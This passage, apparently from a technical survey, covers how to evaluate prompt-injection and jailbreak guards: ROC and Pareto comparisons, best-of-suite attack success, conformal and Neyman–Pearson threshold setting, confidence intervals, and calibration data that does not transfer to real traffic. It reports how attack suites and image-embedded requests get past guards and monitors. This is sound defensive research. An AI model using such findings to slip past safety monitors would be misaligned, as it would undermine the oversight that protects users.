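A detector that catches 98.4% of attacks at 1% FPR catches at least as many at every higher FPR, so its average recall from 0 to 10% FPR must be at least 0.88, and rescaling would only raise that. The 0.850 and the 98.4% therefore can't describe the same curve. Until someone explains the difference, recall at 1% FPR is the safer guide, and DeBERTa is still ahead on that measure.

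Shire and Kim got a clearer result from 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble injections. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 38% of the full set and DistilBERT flagged 47%. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, for five training runs of each detector, looking for an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts. No threshold achieved both. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

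Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight, using results on the full set of harmless prompts, DeBERTa couldn't reach 5% FPR while still catching half of the injections; its lowest was 15.5%. DistilBERT did reach 5%, but its recall fell to 78.9%.

This is because DeBERTa gave many of these harmless prompts the same high scores as the attacks, with 32% scoring 0.9 or more in one training run. Recalibrating the probabilities roughly halved their calibration error but did not change the FPR at a threshold of 0.5.

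Retraining a detector can move the curve itself. Adding 419 harmless examples to DeBERTa's training data reduced its FPR from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A sweep can therefore show the limits of one trained detector on one set of prompts, but not the limits of the method.

A ROC curve depends on the attacks and benign prompts used in the test as well as on the detector, so changing the prompts can also change which detector performs best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), fine-tuned language models did best on prompts like the training data and on a general set of new ones. On a harder set, whose benign prompts contain words typical of attacks, a simple word-frequency model was unexpectedly competitive.

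### Pareto frontiers and mixtures

Many whole defenses have no score threshold to vary, but a tester can still run them in several configurations and plot each one on a graph of attack success rate (ASR) against false-refusal rate. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer with a fixed limit on false refusals needs to consider only those.

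A system can also operate between two points by choosing at random. If it uses configuration 1 with probability 1 − λ and configuration 2 with probability λ, each of its rates is the corresponding weighted average:

- false refusals = (1 − λ)f₁ + λf₂
- attack success = (1 − λ)a₁ + λa₂

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the system moves along the straight line between the two points. The best of these lines form the convex hull of the frontier. The random-refusal line from the previous section is one such line, with an undefended model at one end and a system that refuses everything at the other.

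The same arithmetic works for guards on a ROC curve. In the invented example, Guard B catches 70% of attacks at 0.5% FPR and Guard A catches 90% at 4%. A system that sends three sevenths of requests to A and the rest to B catches 78.6% at 2%. Any single guard that catches less at that FPR is, on paper, a worse choice than the mixture.

As with random refusal, retrying weakens the mixture, because an attack that fools either guard will eventually get through. Assigning each user permanently to one guard stops attackers from reaching the other by retrying, unless they can open several accounts. The hull is therefore a fair standard for single attempts, but it overstates protection against persistent attackers.

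### One dot per defense

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defense of the same name. It tracks how widely the model's attention spreads while it writes, compared with how it spread over the prompt, and dampens or reverses part of one layer's computation when the spread grows. For each of three models, the paper plots nine points, one for no defense, seven for existing defenses and one for TERM. The vertical axis shows the share of attacks blocked, averaged over seven attack methods, and the horizontal axis shows the false-refusal rate, averaged over two sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. On Llama-3.1, TERM blocked 97.0% of attacks and refused 1.4% of harmless prompts. AdaSteer, the strongest existing defense, blocked 91.9% and refused 2.1%.

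TERM's dot dominates all the others on all three models, but this doesn't settle which defense blocks the most attacks at TERM's refusal rate. It would if each rival had a single setting that traded blocked attacks for false refusals, because making a rival more lenient could then only let more attacks through. But these defenses have several settings, and a poor choice can worsen one rate without improving the other. In a test of TERM on Llama-3.1 with two of the attack methods, intervening at either the model's 12th or 32nd layer blocked 99.0% of attacks, but TERM refused 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the 12th layer and 98.8% with the 32nd.

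A tester who had plotted TERM only at the second setting would have dismissed it. Each rival is plotted at one setting, so some of them may also look worse than they would at another. TERM's main setting has the lowest XSTest refusal rate in the researchers' sweeps of layers and window sizes, and XSTest is one of the two prompt sets used for the horizontal axis. For a fairer plot, testers would sweep every defense's settings with similar effort and choose among them using separate data.

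The points on these plots also look more precise than they are. On Gemma-2, TERM's refusal rate was 6.8% and AdaSteer's was 7.2%, a difference of about two prompts out of 550.

Dang and colleagues also rank the defenses by a score that subtracts the false-refusal rate from the share of attacks blocked, so a one-point rise in one cancels out a one-point rise in the other. On Qwen3-14B, TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 72.7% to 79.1% and the false-refusal rate from 2.9% to 7.4%. The score improved by 1.9 points, although the defended model refused more than twice as many harmless prompts.

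### Counting the strongest attack on each goal

The other axis of a frontier depends on how the tester combines several attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested guards for models that read both images and text, using eleven attacks that put a harmful request into another form. Let s(a, b) be 1 if attack a obtains a harmful answer for goal b, and 0 otherwise. With A for the set of attacks and B for the set of goals, the two ways to combine the results are:

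- per-attack average = (1 / |A||B|) Σₐ Σ_b s(a, b)
- best-of-suite ASR = (1 / |B|) Σ_b maxₐ s(a, b)

Best-of-suite ASR counts an attack on a goal as successful if any attack in the suite succeeds on it. Suppose four attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 goals. The per-attack average is 20% however much those goals overlap. Best-of-suite ASR is also 20% if all four attacks succeed on the same 20 goals, but it is 80% if no two succeed on the same goal.

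The real attacks succeeded on mostly different goals. With the best single guard in place, at least one attack in the suite succeeded on 66 of 100 goals against Qwen2.5-VL and 82 of 100 against InternVL3. The average success rate per attack was between 17% and 20%, about a quarter of the rate for an attacker who can try every method.

The difference also affects which defenses seem to work. The researchers tested CIDER, a detector that compares an image with its text before and after removing noise, at four thresholds meant to flag between 1% and 20% of benign inputs. At the 20% threshold, it blocked 9% of attack inputs. But best-of-suite ASR was 89% at all four thresholds, the same as without any defense, because every goal that CIDER protected from one attack could still be achieved with another.

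Best-of-suite ASR has its own weakness, because one attack can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues tested an added step that turns disguised requests into plain text for the guard. None of the ten pairs of guard and model showed a statistically significant improvement in best-of-suite ASR after correction for multiple tests, but nine did when they removed a single attack from the suite. Adding attacks can only raise best-of-suite ASR, so results from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. Reporting both figures, with the results for each attack, avoids most of these problems.

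### A worked frontier

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the guards did badly only because of their default thresholds. An attack succeeds if the guard passes it and the model's answer is harmful. Because the answer doesn't depend on the threshold, they didn't need to rerun the full system at each setting. Instead, they scored the prompts with each guard and reused the judged answers from the undefended model. They confirmed that a threshold that blocks nothing reproduced the undefended model's 89%, and that the default thresholds gave results within two points of the earlier ones.

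The benign prompts came from OR-Bench's hard set, and Qwen2.5-VL refused 26% of them without a guard. With false refusals capped at 35%, a guard could therefore add about nine percentage points.

| Guard on Qwen2.5-VL | ASR at default | False refusals at default | Lowest ASR, budget 35% | Budget 50% | Budget 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 29% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| WildGuard | 76% | 48% | 89% | 74% | 70% |
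| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 47% | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| ThinkGuard | 77% | 47% | 89% | 65% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner | 85% | 70% | 89% | 88% | 88% |

Llama Guard 3's threshold was poorly chosen. A different one lowered its attack success rate by 11 percentage points and raised false refusals by only two points. For the other four guards, the only threshold that kept false refusals within the 35% budget blocked nothing. Even with a 60% budget, no guard's attack success rate fell below 56%, so better thresholds alone could not have made any of them effective against this suite.

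The researchers describe Llama Guard 3 as the only guard with a bad setting, but that conclusion depends on the 35% budget. At a budget of 50%, ThinkGuard's ASR fell from 77% to 65% for about three more points of false refusals, nearly as good a trade-off as Llama Guard 3's.

Part of the limit is that every guard except GuardReasoner reads only text. When a harmful request is inside an image, the accompanying text is a harmless placeholder, so a text-only guard cannot score the attack above a benign image with the same kind of placeholder. This ranking failure is why the researchers tried giving the guards a transcript of the image.

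They tested each of the five guards alone, with the added step that produces plain text, and with a second check of the transcript as well. Together with the undefended model and two other defenses, this made 18 configurations on Qwen2.5-VL. Only four were on the Pareto frontier:

| Configuration | False refusals | Best-of-suite ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a prompt and takes a vote | 24% | 81% |
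| Llama Guard 3 alone | 28% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 with plain text and second check | 33% | 49% |
| WildGuard with plain text and second check | 84% | 43% |

Raising the allowed false-refusal rate from 30% to 35% lowers the best available ASR from 66% to 49%, but going from 35% to 80% does not lower it further. A buyer limited to 30% could assign two fifths of users to the third configuration in the table and the rest to Llama Guard 3 alone, for an expected ASR of about 59%. However, with 100 harmful goals, each ASR has an uncertainty of ±8 to 10 points, so the drop from 66% to 49% is much better established than the one from 49% to 43%.

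The threshold sweep supports stronger conclusions than the grid of configurations because it covers every setting of a guard's threshold. An empty region in the sweep is therefore a limit of that guard on those prompts. The grid covers only the combinations someone tried, so a better one may exist. Zhang and colleagues found one when they put SemanticSmooth behind the WildGuard configuration in the last row, which reduced best-of-suite ASR to 30% and left false refusals at 84%.

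## How is a threshold set so that false refusals stay within a budget?

Suppose a developer decides that a guard may flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, and collects 1,000 harmless prompts to set the threshold. The developer can count how many of the 1,000 score above any given threshold, but the budget applies to prompts that users will send later, and those will score a little differently. The developer can use one of several rules to choose a threshold from the sorted scores. The rules differ in how many of the 1,000 prompts the guard may flag, and in what they guarantee about new prompts.

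### The plain quantile rule and Gradient Cuff

The simplest rule, used in the five-step procedure for matched comparisons, is to let the guard flag exactly the budgeted share of prompts, here ten of the 1,000. The resulting threshold is the empirical 99% quantile. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds this way.

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) introduced an early jailbreak detector that lets its user choose the benign refusal rate. The detector first samples ten replies from the protected model and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. It then makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and estimates how sharply the share of refusals changes. The change tends to be sharper for jailbreaks, so the detector rejects prompts for which the estimate is above a threshold.

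Only the second stage has a threshold to adjust, but the user's budget covers false refusals from both stages. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 5%, the detector may reject 50. If the first stage already rejects 12, the second may reject 38 more, so the threshold is set at the 39th-highest steepness among the remaining prompts.

| Gradient Cuff | Budget 1% | Budget 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, benign prompts refused | 1.2% | 2.2% |
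| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, attacks refused | 79.7% | 88.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, benign prompts refused | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, attacks refused | 53.6% | 74.3% |

The measured rates include the model's own refusals, although the threshold calculation counts only the detector's. They are averages over five runs on 100 benign test prompts. Two refusals in 100 could come from a true rate between 0.2% and 7%, so the test can't show whether the 5% setting was too strict or about right.

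Hu and colleagues also attempted a matched comparison with Self-Reminder, a prompt-based defense. Self-Reminder has no threshold, so they used its benign refusal rate as Gradient Cuff's budget. The match was poor on LLaMA-2, where Self-Reminder refused 13.4% of benign test prompts and Gradient Cuff refused 7.0%. Gradient Cuff's lead is probably real, because it refused more attacks (96.8% against 82.0%) even though its lower benign refusal rate put it at a disadvantage.

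### Why the plain rule often exceeds the budget

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the plain rule on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true false positive rate (FPR). They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them benign, and used each set to choose a threshold for a 5% budget. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

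The calibration prompts are a random sample, so they may include unusually few high-scoring prompts, which makes the threshold too low. If a guard flags m of n calibration prompts, and if the prompts are independent and no two scores are equal, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and n − m. Its average is (m + 1)/(n + 1). In the example, where the guard flags ten of 1,000 prompts, the average is 1.1%, and the true FPR has a 58% chance of being above 1%.

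### The conformal rule

A small correction brings the average down to the budget. For a budget α and n benign scores, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st-smallest score and the guard flags nine of the calibration prompts instead of ten. *IDEA* (2026), which detects hidden backdoors in agents that operate apps, uses exactly this rule.

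The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. This holds when prompts are drawn independently from one unchanging population, but it may not hold between prompts collected last year and prompts sent today, because users and their requests change.

The proof takes a few lines. Let k be the rank that the rule selects. Add one new benign score to the n calibration scores. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The guard flags the new prompt only if its score is above the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the top n + 1 − k places. The probability of this is at most

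(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example, the top ten of 1,001 places lead to a flag, for a probability of 0.999%.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) points out that whole conversations can be exchangeable even if the turns within each one are not. Its guarantee limits missed attacks rather than false refusals.

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that this may not reassure someone who has only one set. A developer with an unlucky set will flag too many benign prompts for as long as the threshold stays in use. In the example, the true FPR averages 1.0% but has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%, and its central 95% range is 0.48% to 1.70%.

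Bates and colleagues also show that the relative spread of the true FPR is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration prompts the guard can flag within the budget. With about 100 flags, the true FPR will usually be within 20% of the budget. That takes 10,000 benign prompts for a budget of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

### The Neyman–Pearson rule

Tong and colleagues proposed a rule that limits the chance of ending up with a bad threshold. The developer chooses the budget α and also a small probability δ, often 5%, of exceeding it. If the guard flags m of n calibration prompts, the probability that its true FPR is above α is at most

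Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n. This is the probability of seeing m or fewer flags if the true FPR were exactly α. The rule picks the largest m for which the sum is no more than δ. For 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, the sum is 2.9% with four flags and 6.6% with five, so the guard may flag four.

| 1,000 prompts, 1% budget | Calibration prompts flagged | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
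|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Neyman–Pearson, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

The extra assurance lowers detection, because the guard's true FPR now averages only half the budget. With more data, less detection is lost. For example, with 10,000 benign prompts the rule allows 83 flags, and the average true FPR rises to 0.84%. *VoteAlign* (2026), which detects images altered to fool a classifier, uses the same rule.

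A deployer who has promised users a limit on false refusals has good reason to choose the Neyman–Pearson rule. The choice matters less for a matched comparison, because each rule depends only on the number of prompts and the budget. Each rule therefore picks the same rank in every guard's list and doesn't favor any guard. The guards' true FPRs can still differ by chance. If their scores are unrelated, two guards that each flag nine of the same 1,000 prompts could easily have true FPRs of 0.8% and 1.2%. A tester should therefore measure the realized FPR, whichever rule set the threshold.

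### How many benign prompts are enough?

The strictest threshold that calibration data can supply is the highest benign score, which flags none of the calibration prompts. Its true FPR exceeds α only if all n prompts scored below the top α share of the population. For independent prompts, that has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, the developer needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α).

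The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. The conformal rule needs fewer prompts because its rank only has to be at most n.

| Budget | Smallest sample, conformal | Smallest sample, Neyman–Pearson at 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

With fewer prompts than this, the usual convention is to set the threshold to infinity, which technically satisfies the budget. *E-valuator* (2025), which uses the Neyman–Pearson approach to monitor AI agents, does so and notes that the monitor then never raises an alarm.

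These are minimums, not recommendations. A guard calibrated on 299 prompts has an average true FPR of only 0.33% against a budget of 1%, so it will miss attacks that it could have caught within the budget. A tester who wants to be confident that several guards all meet the budget also needs more data. For ten guards and 95% overall confidence, δ = 0.5% for each guard is enough, which raises the minimum for a 1% budget from 299 prompts to 528.

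### Tied scores

Many guards give the same score to a large number of prompts. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 benign prompts get the maximum score of 1.0. Every rule above then puts the threshold at 1.0. A guard that flags only scores above the threshold flags nothing, and one that also flags scores equal to the threshold flags 6% of benign prompts.

The strict comparison preserves both guarantees, as *IDEA* and *VoteAlign* note, but it can leave much of the budget unused. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guard that flags an email agent's reply if it copies too much from earlier emails. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 scores for legitimate replies, which would normally flag three of them. The guard flagged none, so at least the top four scores must have been equal.

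Ties put a guard with coarse scores at a disadvantage in a matched comparison, because it may be running at 0% FPR while another guard runs at 1%. The tester can correct this by breaking ties at random. In the example with 60 tied prompts, flagging each prompt that scores 1.0 with probability one sixth would use the whole 1% budget. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which tests whether an online service runs the model it advertises, similarly breaks ties with a random number. Random tie-breaking is better suited to measurement than to deployment, where an attacker could resend a prompt until it got through.

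### Separate data for training, calibration and testing

A guard usually gives lower scores to benign prompts it saw in training than to similar new ones, so a threshold set on the training prompts will be too low to keep false refusals within the budget. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies AI agents that take commands from brain signals, measured this effect for a classifier that confirms commands. The target was to accept at most 5% of false confirmations. The classifier accepted 9.1% when its training data included the calibration data, and 5.3% when the two were separate.

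The test data must also be separate from the data used to set the threshold. A threshold set on the test prompts will match the budget almost exactly on those prompts, even if it doesn't on others. Removing exact duplicates may not fully separate the sets, because many collections contain slight variations on the same request. *IDEA* assigns all the data from any one app to a single set.

### Checking the realized rate

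A tester should measure the realized FPR by counting the flags the guard actually raised. Xiao found that all 21 published results for DonkeyRail's classifiers came from interpolating between points on the ROC curve. Counting the actual flags gave a different FPR for 19 of them. For one simple classifier, the published FPR was 50.0% and the correct figure was 1.5%, or 23 flags in 1,500.

The count also needs a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is a common choice for small rates. If a guard flags 10 of 10,000 new benign prompts, its measured FPR is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the budget is 0.1%, the tester can't rule out a true rate 80% above it.

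If a guard flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, the confidence interval for its false-refusal rate still runs from 0 to 0.4%. *MEMSAD* (2026), which detects planted entries in an AI agent's memory, reports this interval for its own detector. The paper also derives a more general bound on the error, but with 200 calibration samples that bound is too loose to be useful.

*IDEA* treats a detector as consistent with its calibration if the interval contains the target or lies below it. This check is reasonable with thousands of test prompts but easy to pass with 100, so a report should give the numbers of flags and prompts as well as the percentage.

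Sometimes a tester wants a bound that covers every threshold at once, for example to choose the threshold after looking at the results. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured FPR is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true FPR at every threshold. For 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this allows an error of about 1.4 percentage points. A measured FPR of 0.1% could then be a true FPR of 1.5%, which makes the bound useless for a budget of 0.1%. Reducing the allowed error to 0.05 points would take about 7.4 million prompts.

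The DKW bound is loose at low FPRs because it allows the same error at 0.1% as at 50%, where the measured rate varies far more. Bates and colleagues give a bound that also covers all thresholds but is tighter at low rates. For a threshold at the highest of 1,000 benign scores, it limits the true FPR to 0.46% with 90% confidence, while the DKW formula gives about 4%. If the developer decides in advance to use the highest score, the exact limit is 0.23%.

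### When the prompts are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that prompts are independent, an assumption Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Benign test sets often contain many prompts written from one template or sent by one user. If a guard wrongly flags one prompt from such a group, it will probably flag the others in that group.

Xiao's 192 legitimate test replies came from 24 request templates, eight from each. At its default threshold, the guard flagged 70 replies from one of the models, or 36%. An ordinary binomial interval would be about 30% to 43%. Xiao instead resampled whole templates and got an interval of 21.9% to 51.6%, about as wide as 40 independent replies would give.

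The usual formula for this effect is

effective sample size = n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ),

where c is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between the guard's decisions within a group. With c = 8, Xiao's interval implies a correlation of about 0.5. A set of 2,995 prompts built in the same way would be worth roughly 630 independent ones, too few for a 0.1% budget at 95% confidence.

One solution is to keep a single prompt from each group, and another is to treat the group as the unit. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which detects signals hidden in generated text, used 16,384 calibration outputs in 512 groups. The researchers kept only the highest score in each group and set the threshold at the highest of those 512 scores. By the conformal argument, the chance that a new group contains any false detection is at most 1/513, or about 0.2%. A developer of a chatbot guard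 could do the same with conversations, but the budget would then limit the share of conversations that contain a false refusal rather than the share of prompts falsely refused.

### Comparing two guards

Suppose two guards have thresholds set for a 1% FPR, and Guard A catches more attacks than Guard B. The difference could be due to the particular attacks in the test or to the benign prompts that set the thresholds. A bootstrap interval can cover both:

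1. Draw a new benign calibration set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and reset both guards' thresholds on it.
2. Draw a new set of attacks in the same way. If several attacks share a goal or a template, draw whole groups.
3. Calculate the difference in true positive rate (TPR) between the guards.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

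Both guards must use the same draws, since a difficult set of attacks lowers both results. Xiao skipped the first step and kept the thresholds fixed. The resulting interval applies to the guards at those exact thresholds, but it does not account for the chance that another benign sample would have produced different ones.

This can matter as much as the sampling of attacks. The invented Guard A gained about ten points of detection for each point of FPR. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, the true FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which produces a standard deviation of about three points in detection. If the guard catches 60% of 200 attacks, sampling the attacks adds a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A 95% interval would be about ±9 points with both sources of error, compared with ±7 for the attacks alone.

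Some detectors are far more sensitive than this to small changes in the false-positive rate (FPR). On Llama-2, MTK went from missing most SAA attacks to catching all of them as its FPR rose by about two percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that when a threshold is set for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts, chance alone can push the actual FPR up to about 9%. With a calibration set that small, MTK could plausibly have caught almost none of the SAA attacks or all of them.

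The bootstrap interval can be badly wrong when the budget allows only one or two flagged calibration prompts, because every resample then sets its threshold at one of the same few top scores. The only real remedy is to collect more benign prompts.

For guards at fixed thresholds, McNemar's test is a simple way to check whether a difference could be chance. It uses only the attacks on which the guards disagree. Suppose A catches 120 of 200 attacks and B catches 108 of the same 200:

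| Invented example | Only A catches | Only B catches | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guards mostly agree | 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Guards often disagree | 42 | 30 | 0.2 |

If the guards were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A 14-to-2 split would then be surprising, but a 42-to-30 split would not. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.2 in both cases and miss the clear difference in the first. The tester can therefore learn more from saved decisions on each attack than from the two totals.

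The same test works on benign prompts and can show whether two guards' false-refusal rates really differ. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the rates match, especially when each guard flags only a few prompts.

### Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, a paper by Punjabi listed on the ICML 2026 conference site, applies these ideas to jailbreak guards. Punjabi tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts designed to look harmful, taken from XSTest and the hard set of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the guards flagged between 5% and 92% of the benign paraphrases.

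Punjabi's method, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, sets a separate threshold for each prompt by comparing the prompt's guard score with the scores of its paraphrases. If a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the prompt's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With nine paraphrases, it would be the highest one time in ten. Flagging only prompts that outscore all nine would give an FPR of at most 10%, however the guard computes its scores.

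| Five guards, lowest to highest | Default threshold | After calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign content flagged | 5–92% | 11–23% |
| JailbreakBench attacks flagged | 36–100% | 10–42% |

Four of the guards caught only 10–14% of attacks after calibration, and Llama Guard 4 caught 42%. Every guard flagged at least 11% of benign prompts, so those four flagged attacks at most about three percentage points more often than benign prompts, which is hardly better than refusing at random. The benign prompts were unusually difficult, so the guards may separate attacks from ordinary requests much better than this.

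The main objection to the method is that its guarantee depends on the paraphrases being exchangeable with the original. Users make typing mistakes, leave sentences unfinished and add irrelevant details, all of which a paraphrasing program may tidy up. If a guard tends to score tidy text lower, the original will have the highest score too often and the FPR will exceed its limit. In the audit, the ranks were clearly non-uniform for every guard. Punjabi takes this as evidence about the guards' thresholds, but paraphrases that differ systematically from the originals could produce the same pattern.

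Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases could also make a guard miss real attacks. A paraphrase of a harmful request is usually still harmful, so a guard that responds only to meaning would score them all about equally high. The original would then not stand out from its paraphrases, and the guard would miss it despite its high score. A single threshold set on other people's benign prompts avoids this problem, but its guarantee on false refusals depends on those prompts resembling the ones the guard will receive.

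## Which benign prompts should set the threshold?

A threshold that flags 1% of one collection of harmless prompts can flag 20% of another. The guarantees of threshold-setting rules hold only for prompts like those in the calibration set, so a tester has to decide what kind of prompts the guard should handle. The best default is recent traffic from the system the guard will protect. Most published tests use other prompts because researchers rarely have access to such traffic.

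### Three sources of benign prompts

Curated instructions are the easiest benign prompts to get. Databricks employees wrote the prompts in Dolly, and a language model generated most of those in Alpaca. Both sets consist mainly of clear, self-contained tasks, and almost none are harmful. Real users paste in long documents, swear, role-play and leave sentences unfinished, and guards often give such prompts higher scores. A threshold set on curated instructions therefore tends to be too low, and the guard exceeds its false-refusal budget on real users' prompts.

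Curated sets also differ from one another. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers. On one version of Llama, HERALD flagged 5.3% of Alpaca prompts but none of the prompts in a coding set and a school mathematics set. Its average over seven sets was 1.2%, which would rise if another set like Alpaca replaced the mathematics set.

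Logged traffic comes from people who wanted an answer. WildChat holds conversations with a free chatbot built on ChatGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors try out different models, and ToxicChat comes from a public demonstration of Vicuna. These visitors may have little in common with the customers of a bank or a hospital. Flag rates also differ between logs. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company can avoid this problem by using its own logs, but outsiders usually can't check the results. All logs contain some harmful requests.

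Hard-benign sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They test whether a guard reacts to alarming words or to what the user wants. A threshold set on them is usually too high for ordinary traffic, so the guard misses attacks it could have caught without exceeding the allowed false-refusal rate. XSTest is also small. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard called Arbiter has a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest, or about 12 of its 250 harmless prompts. Lowering that rate to 1% would require raising the threshold until ten of those 12 passed, and the number of missed attacks would then depend on how the guard scored a few unusual prompts.

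### Thresholds that don't transfer

Tehabsim and colleagues set five detectors to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set, on each of four models, then ran them on prompts from real users. One of the detectors, MTK, flagged 11.6% of ToxicChat prompts on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5% of prompts. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

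Most of the pairs were also above the roughly 9% that chance could explain with only 200 calibration prompts. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. Jailbreaks hidden in WildChat don't seem to explain it either, because removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

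MTK and the linear probe may have exceeded the budget partly because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, which would make new Dolly prompts look especially safe. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use Dolly this way, and they also exceeded the budget on all four models.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought false positives close to 5% and lowered detection. MTK's average catch rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The results on Mistral show how the wrong benign data can also spoil a comparison between detectors:

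| Mistral, 5% budget | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| GradSafe | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 13.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

With thresholds from Dolly, the probe and GradSafe look equally good at a 5% budget, but GradSafe flags nearly twice as many real users' prompts. With thresholds from ToxicChat, the probe leads by almost 16 points, even though its realized FPR is lower (2.8% against about 5%). The researchers adapted GradSafe to Mistral themselves, so these results don't necessarily apply to the original method.

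Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a much larger gap when they extended GradSafe to whole conversations. A threshold that flagged about 9% of 183 synthetic chats flagged about 91% of 2,000 WildChat conversations. A language model had written the synthetic chats, on subjects like cooking and travel, and most were two turns long. The WildChat conversations were longer, which gave the detector more chances to raise a false alarm because it uses the highest score from any part of a conversation. Some also contained real jailbreaks. Both differences complicate the comparison, but a detector that flags anywhere near 91% of conversations can't be deployed.

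### Conversations, robots and tool outputs

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) describe a monitor that scores conversations partly by how far they drift from their starting topic. They first set its threshold at 0.018 so that it caught 90% of the gradual attacks in CoSafe, a collection of attack conversations. At that threshold, the monitor also flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share.

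A threshold just above zero seemed to work perfectly because the attacks and the comparison conversations differed in length. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns, while every conversation in the comparison group has one. A single turn can't drift, so the comparison group scored almost zero. Almost any real conversation of several turns would exceed that threshold.

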